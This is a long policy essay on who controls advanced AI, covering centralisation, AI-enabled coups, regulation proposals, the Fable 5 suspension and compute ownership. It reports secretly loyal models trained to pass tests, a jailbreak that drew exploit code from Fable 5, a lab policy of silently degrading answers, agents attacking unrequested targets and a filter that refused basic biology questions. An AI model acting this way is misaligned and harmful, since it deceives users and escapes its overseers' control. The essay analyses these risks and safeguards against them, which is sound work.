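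The other claim about numbers is that having fewer labs makes theft less likely. If five labs each have a 10 percent chance of losing their model's weights in a year, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses them is 41 percent. A single lab with the same defences would have a 10 percent chance. But spies who had divided their efforts among five labs could now concentrate on one. If that raised its risk to 41 percent, merging the labs would not have made theft less likely, and the stolen model would probably be better than any of the five. This argument for merging therefore depends on the merged lab having much better security, which governments might also be able to provide to five separate labs.

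### Who would be at the centre

"Central control" can refer to at least four arrangements, and an argument for one is often no argument for another.

If only a few private labs develop advanced AI, the public has fewer developers to watch and fewer sets of weights to guard. But the labs still race each other, as OpenAI and Anthropic do now, so this arrangement should not satisfy someone who wants central control in order to end racing.

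A single national project would end the race within one country. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended such a project, modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. But the commission's aim was for the United States to reach AGI before China. The people running a project with that aim would have little reason to slow down, and China might speed up in response.

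An international consortium could end the race between countries if both the United States and China joined and each could check that the other had no secret data centre. But its members could deadlock, and the country that hosted the chips could seize them. The international body that Altman and Pachocki propose would coordinate the leading developers and make it possible to slow them down but, unlike the consortium, would not need to build anything itself.

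A ruling AI would leave no person at the top. It might be harder to bribe than a politician, and nobody could inherit its position. But its designers would have to give it the right aims before handing over power, because they might be unable to correct it later. The argument that people can't be trusted with power supports this arrangement only if AI can be trusted with it. That argument doesn't support a national project, because people would run it.

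*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research non-profit Forethought, found that the effect of merging projects on racing was unclear. A merger would end competition between American companies, but it could intensify the race with China, and nobody knows whether it would lengthen the American lead. The paper also found the effect on security unclear, since a single project would have less to defend but might attract more determined attacks.

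They were more confident that a merger would concentrate power. If there are several labs, a customer refused by one can go to another, and a lab that behaves badly faces others with comparable AI. The leaders of a single project, and the government officials who oversee it, would face neither check. The researchers tentatively concluded, mainly for this reason, that centralising would be bad overall. They thought making either arrangement safer would be more useful than pushing for a merger that might turn out well or badly.

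Forethought compares a single project with a handful of projects, so its conclusion doesn't support giving everyone the strongest models. It does weaken the argument that competing projects should be merged because races are dangerous.

### Could absolute power improve people?

Most defenders of central control treat concentrated power as a drawback worth accepting. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (August 2026), Seth Herd argued that it might be less of a drawback than people think. Herd assumes that artificial superintelligence (ASI) obeys whoever controls it, and asks what would happen if one person or a small group controlled it.

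Herd argues that "secure power probably purifies". Past rulers lived in danger, since a king who lost his throne might see his family tortured. They also needed their subjects' labour to pay for their armies, and their advisers flattered them. Herd attributes much of the suffering under dictators to these conditions. His examples include Leopold II's brutality in the Congo, which served the rubber trade, and a Soviet party official who promised to triple meat production and slaughtered so many animals that he crippled later output.

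A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear, would not need to exploit anyone, and could get an honest answer to any question. Making everyone rich would cost almost nothing. Herd thinks most people wish others more good than harm, so most rulers would then be generous and become better over time. He puts the chance of good or very good results at 90 to 99 percent, and the risk of very bad ones at 1 to 10 percent.

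He expects wide access to be worse than central control. He compares AI that can design new weapons and build better AI to "a gun that can turn into a nuke". Preventing disaster would require watching every laboratory and data centre, and whoever did the watching would have the concentrated power that wide access was supposed to avoid. Giving people weaker AI wouldn't protect them much, because a leader strong enough to stop every superweapon could probably also crush any opposition.

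Herd qualifies this heavily. He supports open models today and probably for the next generation. He would prefer a small group to one ruler, and a group under democratic direction to either, but he would most prefer a slowdown or a pause. He claims only that concentration may be the least bad practical option if that fails.

The argument is somewhat stronger if wide access carries a risk every year while choosing a ruler carries a risk only once. If wide access carried a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year, the cumulative risk would pass 10 percent in the eleventh year. Someone could therefore accept Herd's worst estimate for a bad ruler and still prefer concentration. But the risk of a bad ruler also repeats if rulers can change for the worse or have successors.

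Herd's evidence is also thin. He says his odds are uncertain and few people have studied the question. He discusses Russian serfdom at length to show that nobles mistreated serfs mainly for gain, but says that all he knows about the period came from asking two AI models. A reader replied that people who will hurt others for a small profit aren't good people in bad circumstances. Without the profit, they would have one less reason to hurt others but would still be indifferent to them.

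Other readers, commenting on a companion debate, *How risky would it be to make powerful AI*, doubted that security makes people better. One observed that many people are already physically safe but still worry about what others think of them, so a ruler might reshape a culture to win admiration. Herd agreed that this was a concern, but thought the easiest way to win approval would be to make people's lives better. Another reader argued that a three-year-old who gets every wish from an AI, and faces difficulty only by asking for it, would probably not grow into a wise adult. Herd answered that rulers needn't become wise, as long as they care about other people's welfare slightly more than they want those people to suffer.

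Herd's opponent in the debate, who writes as cousin_it, saw less danger in wide access than Herd did. He argued that the most likely basement weapons, such as engineered germs and internet worms, spread by copying themselves, and that the world's "immune systems" against them improve as technology does. He admitted that some weapon might have no defence, but thought the danger from overlords was much more certain.

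Another gap in Herd's case is that his odds apply only to a ruler whose power is already secure. The contest to win that power would favour people ruthless enough to enter it, and they would have to act while they still had rivals to fear. Herd acknowledges both points and expects that the transition could be rough.

### Rulers who no longer need followers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine that transition in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), also from Forethought. They start from the fact that nobody can seize or run a state alone. Soldiers and officials have to carry out orders, and many of them can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to remove the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Elite troops refused to storm the building where the opposition had gathered, and the coup collapsed within days.

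AI could remove this check by replacing the people whose cooperation a ruler needs. If robots and drones did most of the fighting and AI systems did most of the administration, a president could order them to fire on a crowd or ignore a court. They would comply if their developers had built them simply to obey the person in charge. In Emerson's terms, soldiers and officials would lose their power over the ruler because the ruler would no longer depend on them.

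A plotter might not even hold office. Davidson and colleagues describe secret loyalties, in which someone inside a lab trains a model to behave normally while serving that person's interests. The model could pass every ordinary test and, if it helped build its successors, give them the same loyalty. An army that bought the lab's systems to use as soldiers would then have a force that served that person instead of its commanders.

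The third danger is exclusive access to advanced AI. The head of a leading lab, or a politician who controlled the lab, might have an AI far better than any human at hacking, weapons design and political strategy. Millions of copies could work on a plan to seize power, and nobody outside would have a comparable AI to detect or resist it. An elected leader could use the same advantage without military force, by discrediting opponents and weakening the courts through steps that each looked lawful.

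A single project makes several of these dangers worse. If the army, the police and the ministries all ran on one model, a plotter could compromise them all by training a secret loyalty into it, whereas if they used models from four labs, the plotter would have to corrupt four training processes. A single project also gives its leaders exclusive access to its AI, at least until outsiders gain access too.

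Herd agrees with Davidson and colleagues at Forethought that a ruler with superintelligence would not need the public. Herd thinks such a ruler would therefore have no reason to exploit people, while Davidson and colleagues worry that the ruler would have no reason to listen to them. Both could be right, in which case people would live comfortably for as long as the ruler wished. But Davidson and colleagues' argument about coups rests on a weaker assumption, that some powerful people would abuse power if nobody could stop them, and history has plenty of examples. Herd's argument requires most powerful people to treat a public they don't need well, which no absolute ruler has yet had the chance to do.

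### Safeguards and the centralisers' reply

Davidson and colleagues propose rules for both labs and governments. Developers should train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks, and military systems should obey the law rather than one commander. Outside auditors should look for secret loyalties, and security staff should stop insiders from tampering with models. Labs should publish what their systems can do and how they are meant to behave, and should share their strongest capabilities with several independent bodies. A legislature with access to the same AI as the president, for example, would be more likely to notice a plot.

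These measures would make a coup harder, but most of them work only if somebody can enforce them. Anthropic's instruction to Claude to refuse even Anthropic is a real obstacle to an executive who simply types a request, but much less of one to an executive who can retrain the model without colleagues finding out. Requiring several people in different institutions to approve each training run would help, as long as no one person could replace them all.

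A defender of central control can reply that coups don't require a central project. Any of several labs could build an AI with a secret loyalty, and if millions of people had takeover-capable AI, many more could try to seize power. Somebody would have to be strong enough to stop them. On this view, it is better to have one heavily guarded system and divide political control of it. A legislature could set its priorities, courts could hear complaints about it, and no official could give it orders alone. Herd suggests something similar for a small group, whose AI would be built so that no member could gain by betraying the others.

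This reply is convincing against the view that wide access alone would prevent coups, but less so against Forethought's preference for several projects, because a rival lab with comparable AI can check whether the guards are doing their job. The political controls would also have to be in place before the system became powerful enough to ignore them. A government that centralised AI in a hurry, to win a race or respond to an attack, would probably build the system first and argue about the controls afterwards.

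## The case for a few builders bound by public rules

Legislators can put political controls on powerful AI without first merging the labs that build it. People who favour this approach expect a few companies to build the strongest systems, and want laws that restrain both those companies and the governments that oversee them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has developed this position in several essays. In August 2026 he defended it against the investor Gavin Baker, who thought it would leave control with companies like Anthropic.

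### Baker's two options

Baker said on the *All-In* podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei say Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". The remark is second-hand at best, but Baker's argument doesn't depend on it. As TechFeed summarised it, he thought a society that considers AI dangerous can either leave it to a few companies and politicians because it is too dangerous to spread, or spread it as widely as possible because it is too dangerous to concentrate. Baker preferred the second option, because relying on people with absolute power to be kind has rarely worked.

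Amodei called this "a false choice". He compared regulation to the courts, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people much better than mob justice does. He wrote that institutions at their best can "vest power in ideas rather than people", and so decentralise power.

Courts do this because a judge has to give reasons, a higher court can overrule her, and a poor tenant can make a rich landlord answer a claim. An AI regulator might have none of these features. If the president could fire its head at will, and the head decided cases in secret, regulation would concentrate power much as Baker fears. Amodei is right that there are more than two options, but whether his option decentralises power depends on how legislators design the regulator.

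### Why training costs favour a few suppliers

Amodei also argued that AI tends to concentrate power for reasons that have nothing to do with regulation. He pointed to scaling laws, the observed regularities by which models improve as developers use more compute. In a simple version, a model's average error in predicting text, *E*, depends on the compute used to train it, *C*:

*E* = *aC*<sup>−*b*</sup>,

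where *a* and *b* are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If *b* is 0.05, close to early estimates for language models, cutting the error by 10 percent takes about eight times as much compute. The next 10 percent takes eight times as much again. Small reductions in error can bring large gains in what a model can do, so labs keep paying for them.

Training is also a fixed cost, since a lab pays the same to train a model whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Let *F* be what a lab must spend each year to stay at the frontier, and let *M* be what all customers together pay each year beyond the cost of serving them. The number of frontier labs that can cover their costs is then at most

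*M* / *F*.

If *M* is $30 billion and *F* is $6 billion, the market can support five labs. If *F* rises to $15 billion and the market doesn't grow, it can support two. Large providers can also serve customers at a lower cost, because a chip can work on many requests at once and costs less per answer when it is busy.

The real numbers change quickly, and *M* also grows because better models attract more spending. But the cost of entry is already very high. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. He adds that universities can hardly get access to systems built on their own research.

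In Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety, accepts the scaling argument. He observes that computers became personal in the 1970s because they got smaller and cheaper, whereas AI systems are moving into ever larger data centres. He worries that concentration could be the "default path". But he argues that technology alone doesn't determine the outcome, because voters and legislators can still decide how much efficiency to give up for individual autonomy. He concludes that no single entity should be in charge.

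### What would weaken the mechanism

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. If they cut the cost of training by two-thirds each year, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $110 million two years later, and many more companies could afford one. However, the leading labs can combine the same algorithms with their larger budgets to train a better model. Better algorithms therefore make any given level of ability more widely available without necessarily closing the gap with the leaders. They would disperse power most if last year's model were good enough for nearly everything people wanted, and least if a slight lead were enough to win.

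Distilling a stronger model reduces the follower's costs but not the leader's. If copying became quick and cheap, leaders would have less time to recover their spending and might restrict access to their best models. There are already signs of this. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, published in July 2026, describes an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade its product's answers when users seemed to be training a competing AI. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected.

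Amodei thinks open weights help only a little, because they shift power to whoever has the most chips, mostly the frontier labs again. This is a good argument about anyone who wants to run millions of copies of a model, but a weaker one about a shopkeeper who needs a single copy. With open weights she can move her agent from one data centre to another, so the owner of the chips can charge her but cannot easily change what the agent does. Power over chips is also less concentrated in practice if small models can do her work on a laptop.

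The leading AI companies already have only a small lead over their rivals. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Some of those Chinese models have open weights, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that one of them, Kimi K3, had approached the performance of the American frontier. This evidence fits a market with a few leaders, none of which can stay far ahead for long, and doesn't suggest that one company must end up with everything.

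The concentration also depends on the rules, since governments decide whether distillation is lawful and who may buy chips. Amodei supports tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China because he thinks autocracies could use AI for permanent repression. Such controls deliberately concentrate compute in the United States and allied countries, so his programme would spread power within democracies while concentrating it in fewer countries.

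### Checks on companies and governments

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed that governments treat frontier models like aircraft, which need a regulator's approval to fly. Any model trained with more than a set amount of compute would go to an outside tester, which could be a government agency or a government-authorised private organisation. The tester would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated research that could speed up the others. The government could block a model only if it posed an unacceptable risk in one of those four areas, and there would be protections against political favouritism.

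Amodei also wants limits on the state. He would ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use and require those used abroad to respond to courts and legislatures as well as commanders. He would stop agencies from buying bulk data about citizens from private companies for surveillance. He also proposes that anyone facing adverse government action, such as a prosecution or a regulatory penalty, have access to AI at least as capable as what the government uses in that case.

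The right to AI advice would address an imbalance, such as when a small business faces a tax claim. As with the tenant's AI lawyer, the right would have to cover computing time as well as the model. The supply would also have to be secure, because a state can cut people off from a model as well as use one against them. In June 2026, for example, the US government temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5.

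Amodei wants AI companies to have independent governance. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to hold the company to its mission. Such a body can help if it has enough information and can replace the company's leaders. But a company that designs its own check has an interest in keeping it weak, and its investors lose money if the check is too strict.

In an interview quoted by Fortune (2026), Amodei said there was "a certain randomness" to who had ended up in front, and he doesn't claim that companies like his have a special right to lead. This weakens any case for relying on the current leaders' character and strengthens his case for checks that would work on whoever held their jobs.

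### Whether rules would entrench the leaders

David Sacks, the podcast's co-host and a former White House adviser on AI, accuses Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. In his view, Anthropic frightens the government into adopting rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. Kahn reported Sacks's warning that a "DMV for AI" would keep models waiting in long queues and handicap the United States against China. (The DMV, or Department of Motor Vehicles, licenses drivers and is notorious for its queues.) Sacks also wrote that Amodei considers frontier AI too powerful to distribute, while he and his allies consider it "too powerful to centralize". In October 2023, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, had used X to accuse Amodei, Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of seeking regulatory capture.

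The worry has a sound economic basis. Suppose testing and paperwork cost every covered company $20 million a year. That would be 0.03 percent of revenue for Anthropic, whose annual revenue was running at about $65 billion in August, but 3.3 percent for a rival with $600 million in revenue. The leading labs also know far more about frontier models than any official does, so a regulator would have to rely on them for much of its information. Amodei supports a body like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that supervises American stockbrokers, which would make this problem worse unless the government watched it closely.

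Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to support rules that slow the frontier labs and favour smaller competitors. He says California's frontier AI law, SB 53, exempts companies below $500 million, and that the testing he has discussed with the US government is stricter for the most capable models. He adds that slowing only the best models would hurt Anthropic and let its rivals catch up.

Exemptions answer the objection for companies well below the threshold, such as a start-up with $50 million in revenue, which would pay nothing. Exemptions do less for a company just above the threshold, which is big enough to challenge the leaders but still earns far less than they do. A sliding scale, with duties that grow with a model's capabilities and the developer's revenue, would help.

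Exemptions for small companies also create a safety problem, because a small company can build a dangerous model. A revenue threshold could exempt a well-funded lab that had not started selling anything. A compute threshold would catch that lab, but better algorithms would let later developers build equally capable models without reaching it. If regulators kept lowering the threshold in response, they would eventually cover the small companies that the exemption was meant to protect. Thresholds based on capability avoid this, but somebody has to test a model before knowing whether it exceeds the threshold.

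Kahn also replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though a sandwich shop there faces plenty of regulation. This shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but a restaurant costs very little to open compared with a frontier lab. His other example, the car industry, is closer because it is expensive to enter, and he thinks regulation isn't the main reason it has few large companies.

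The capture objection is therefore a good argument against some rules, but a weak one against having rules at all. Leaving AI unregulated would create a similar problem, because training would still be expensive. There would still be few leading labs, and they would face fewer limits.

### A public research commons or public ownership

Konwinski accepts that AI could help people build biological weapons, but thinks safety has become an excuse for letting private companies decide who may do frontier research. He writes that good intentions "are not a governance system". He wants a research commons, an open institution where scientists from universities and companies could use frontier-scale compute and the best models. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it.

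Konwinski's model is the internet, which grew on open protocols that no company owned. The comparison is imperfect, because data centres cost billions and protocols can be copied almost for free. He concedes that the commons would not match the largest labs' budgets, but hopes that limited resources would push its researchers towards ideas the labs had missed. That is plausible for safety research, where outsiders can find faults without training a bigger model. The commons would be a poor check on a lab that refused to share its best model, unless the law required the lab to give researchers access.

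In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that the two companies may fail as investments because their models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and compete with free ones that are nearly as good. Under their proposal, the government would take over the labs if investors abandoned them. The labs' research arms would become something like national laboratories, overseen by Congress, and local or regional utilities would run the data centres under strict price rules.

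Public ownership would change both who gets the income and who gives the orders, which regulation alone does not do. It could also stop competing labs from duplicating each other's training runs. But the state would be the builder, the safety inspector and a major military customer at the same time. Several readers of Schneier's blog objected that they wouldn't trust the present administration, and one wouldn't trust any government. The plan would require boards and inspectors that the president could not dismiss. It also depends on the labs failing first, but Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in May.

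The two proposals are compatible, since a country could fund a commons now and nationalise AI companies later if they went bankrupt. Amodei worries that neither companies nor governments can safely be trusted with AI alone. Konwinski would address this by adding an institution that neither fully controls, whereas Schneier and Sanders would rely on democratic control of the government.

### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

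By the autumn, Amodei thought testing finished models was no longer enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI was now speeding up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He wanted independent evaluators to work inside every frontier lab with employee-level access, much as bank supervisors work inside banks.

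Amodei's follow-up essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed legislation. He rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but wanted the government to be able to stop a model's training, internal use or public release. A lab could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later models for the first 60 to 90 days after training it, and an agency could extend the wait. The agency could also hold back models that reached set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

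Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the waiting period's effect for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the waiting period started in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, he expected it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians with wide uncertainty. Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and so would probably require an agreement with China.

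Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought this absurdly short. Over six generations of models, the waits would total only 84 days.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise over time, but developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each one. In August, Altman had criticised people who would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). He and Brockman now presented the limits as a way to preserve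 human freedom.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a shared measure a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. The measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub>, …, *p*<sub>*N*</sub> to the *N* words that actually come next, its perplexity is

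(*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*N*</sub>)<sup>−1/*N*</sup>.

A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Perplexity is useful because labs can measure it early and it follows the scaling laws closely. But a lab can make a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity, by giving it tools or training it to reason for longer. A limit on perplexity alone would push labs towards those methods.

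### Who could stop a model

Under Amodei's plan, Congress would write the law and an agency would apply it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, called this "something close to a license to train". The agency would have great power, since it could stop a company's next model before the public had seen it. Amodei wants a defined process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland replies that disputed judgements are unavoidable while the science of measuring risk is so poor, but he would still prefer that the government make them rather than the companies.

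Amodei, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), wrote that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the regulator should not protect a company from being sued. If the labs captured the federal agency, a state legislature or a jury could then still act against the labs, which would limit the damage. However, no American body could stop a Chinese lab. If Chinese developers kept their pace, delaying American labs by 3.5 to 5 months would use up much of an American lead of 6 to 12 months.

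Altman and Brockman's proposal is much less clear about who decides. Parekh noted that it specifies neither a role for government nor a means of enforcement. If the labs agreed on the limits and judged one another's safeguards, a few companies would decide how capable everyone's AI could become, which is close to the arrangement Baker feared. If each lab judged its own safeguards, there might be no effective limit. Downes (2026) read the proposal this way in *People must remain in control of the future*. An agreement between competitors might also break antitrust law, and Amodei had written in September that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

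Both plans would change the competition between large and small developers. If a limit held the leaders in place while algorithms kept improving, more companies could afford to reach it each year, and the leaders' advantage would shrink. But no newcomer could overtake them by building something better, and regulators would have to watch a growing number of developers.

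## Who controls an AI that an individual directs

Amodei's plan and OpenAI's are both about which models reach the public. Even after someone starts directing a model, other parties can overrule her. For example, within four days of the release of Anthropic's newest model in June 2026, researchers learned that it would quietly give some of them worse answers, and then Anthropic switched it off for everyone to comply with a government order.

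### Access: the suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted organisations, which used it to defend software against attack. On 12 June, the US government sent the company an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

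Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, to whom the order didn't apply. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

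The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had jailbroken Fable 5, meaning they had got round its safeguards. They had prompted the model to find software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same code. The company had an obvious interest in making the problem look minor. But even if the government was right about the danger, its process was poor. By Anthropic's account, the letter contained no specific details of the concern, and officials described their evidence only verbally.

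On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a selected group. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts that group at over 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day. Approved organisations therefore regained Mythos 5, the less restricted version, five days before individuals regained Fable 5. OpenAI had meanwhile released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers, at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*.

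When Fable 5 returned to the public, Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99 percent of cases. The filter also stopped harmless coding requests more often and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reported that some users complained that Fable 5 now refused basic biology questions.

The loss was probably small for most people, because Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models stayed available. By Emerson's test, a user who could switch to one of them was not very dependent on Fable 5. A business whose software called Fable 5 automatically probably lost more, because its tools could fail until someone connected them to another model. The shopkeeper with the stock-ordering agent would have relied on her software firm to do this, and might have noticed only that her orders were late.

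The next such order could be narrower only if companies know who their users are. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to work out which of their staff are foreign nationals and whether those staff can reach restricted models, even indirectly. If labs also checked the nationality of their public users, a government could cut off only one nationality. Americans would be less likely to lose access by accident, but everyone would have to prove their identity to use an AI, and it would be easier to exclude particular people.

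### Instructions and weights: worse answers without notice

The earlier dispute was about a passage in Fable 5's system card, Anthropic's 319-page document on the model's safety. According to the passage, the model would give weaker help with frontier AI development without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, contrasted this with the limits on cybersecurity and biology, which openly sent users to a less powerful model.

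The programmer Willison (2026) quoted the methods on his blog. Anthropic could change the user's request before the model processed it, add "steering vectors" (numbers inserted into the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction), or use a small set of extra trained weights. With the last two methods, whoever holds the weights can change what the model does with a user's instructions without altering the instructions themselves.

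Anthropic expected the secret weakening to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. The people affected would have had great difficulty finding out. Suppose a model normally succeeds at 80 percent of a researcher's tasks, and weakening cuts this to 60 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test, she would need to compare about 80 tasks done by the weakened model with about 80 done by the normal one. If weakening cut the success rate only to 75 percent, she would need about 1,100 of each. She would also need access to an unweakened copy, which only Anthropic could give her.

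Anthropic said it kept the safeguard secret because it could target a hidden one more narrowly and release it sooner, according to its statement in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. People can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way around it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. This trade-off is real, but it applies to nearly every safeguard, so a lab that accepted the argument once could accept it for almost any other.

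After a day of protest, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible. It kept the limits, but requests that triggered them would now go openly to Opus 4.8. Goldman quoted Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who objected that Anthropic still let itself use its top model for frontier research while hindering others. Public pressure worked quickly, but users could protest only because Anthropic had disclosed the policy in the document.

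### Chips: who owns the machines

Labs, too, have suppliers of compute that can overrule them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone held around 25 percent of all compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent.

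These figures describe who owns chips, but other companies often use them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies. OpenAI used perhaps 10 to 15 percent of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half. That leaves plenty of capacity outside the top labs, some of which a smaller company could rent to run an open model. All of these estimates rely on company disclosures and outside analysts, and they miss some owners.

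A person who uses Claude depends on Anthropic, which depends mainly on Amazon and Google. A person who uses Meta's agent depends mostly on Meta for the chips, weights and account. Fewer companies can interrupt the Meta user's service, but no other company in the chain has any reason to object if Meta treats her badly. Meta also runs its advertising and content recommendations on AI chips, so her agent competes for capacity with the business that earns most of Meta's money.

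### Income: what a supplier can charge

A supplier can't normally take the shopkeeper's earnings directly, but it can raise its fee. Let *v* be what the agent is worth to her each month, *v*<sub>2</sub> what the best alternative would be worth, *f*<sub>2</sub> the alternative's fee, and *s* the monthly equivalent of the trouble of switching. She will stay as long as her present fee *f* satisfies

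*f* ≤ *f*<sub>2</sub> + (*v* − *v*<sub>2</sub>) + *s*.

Suppose her agent is worth $500 a month to her, and a rival company's agent would be worth $450 and cost $30. Moving her records and teaching the new agent her habits would cost her the equivalent of $50 a month. Her supplier can then charge up to $130 before she leaves. If she could take the agent's memory with her at no cost, the limit would fall to $80. If the rival's agent were also worth $500, it would fall to $30.

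The harder it is for a user to leave a supplier, the more of her gain the supplier can take, no matter how freely she directs the agent. The supplier can also change its terms quickly. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic planned to include it in several subscriptions only until 7 July and then charge subscribers separately for it. It later extended that date by five days.

### Meta's promises, layer by layer

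In his August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg made several promises about personal agents. Each covers some layers of control and leaves others with Meta.

| Promise | Layer it affects | What Meta keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A fully private mode | Instructions, including the information users give the agent | The chips, the weights and the power to close accounts |
| Free versions for billions of people | Access | The power to set and change the free allowance |
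| An auction for extra compute | Chips | Ownership of the chips and control of how many to build |
| Agents that serve the user's goals | Instructions | The power to write the safety limits |
| Board approval of the criteria for releasing models | Weights and access | The decision itself, since the board is part of Meta |
| Publication of some models' weights | Weights | The choice of which models to publish |

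The private mode is the most valuable of these if it works as Zuckerberg describes, because even Meta would be unable to see a user's information or give anyone else access to it. He compares it to WhatsApp, where the sender's phone encrypts a message and only the recipient's phone can decrypt it. But WhatsApp's servers only pass the message on, whereas a model has to process the text to answer it. Meta would therefore have to run the model on the user's own device, or on servers with sealed hardware that hides the data from Meta's staff. Outside experts would need to inspect such servers before users had much reason to trust them.

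Privacy also makes misuse harder to police. Anthropic required that Fable 5 customers' data be kept for 30 days to study jailbreaks and stop attacks, and admitted that this had real downsides with customers. Zuckerberg wants labs to help law enforcement identify people who try to misuse their systems, but Meta could not identify someone whose requests it couldn't see. Meta might solve this by leaving the most dangerous capabilities out of the private mode, but then the users who most wanted privacy would get a weaker agent.

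The board is a modest check. Zuckerberg writes that he should not be the sole decision-maker, and directors would approve the safety criteria and review whether each release meets them. He also acknowledges that Meta is founder-controlled, so directors who displeased him could lose their seats. They could still embarrass him by resigning publicly, which might stop an obviously reckless release. But the promise concerns which models Meta releases, and it gives a user no appeal if Meta closes her account or changes her agent's behaviour.

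None of the promises covers who would own the income. Zuckerberg expects people to earn more by using their agents, but they would own no part of Meta unless they bought shares.

### An equal price and very unequal amounts

Zuckerberg says the auction would guarantee everyone the lowest possible price for compute and direct capacity to "whatever people collectively find most valuable". Suppose it sets a single price of *p* dollars per unit. A user who spends *b* dollars then gets

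*q* = *b* / *p*.

The auction charges everyone the same price per unit of compute, so a firm that spends $2 million a month gets 100,000 times as much as a person who spends $20, whatever that price is.

Big spenders also affect how much compute everyone else can buy. If a million people each spend $20 a month on a fixed supply of compute and 100 firms each spend $2 million a month, the people contribute $20 million of the $220 million total and get 9 percent of the compute. If the firms double their budgets, the price rises by 91 percent and the people's share falls below 5 percent. Each person still spends $20 but gets little more than half as much compute. Meta could prevent this by building 91 percent more capacity, but it would have to build it as fast as the firms' budgets grew.

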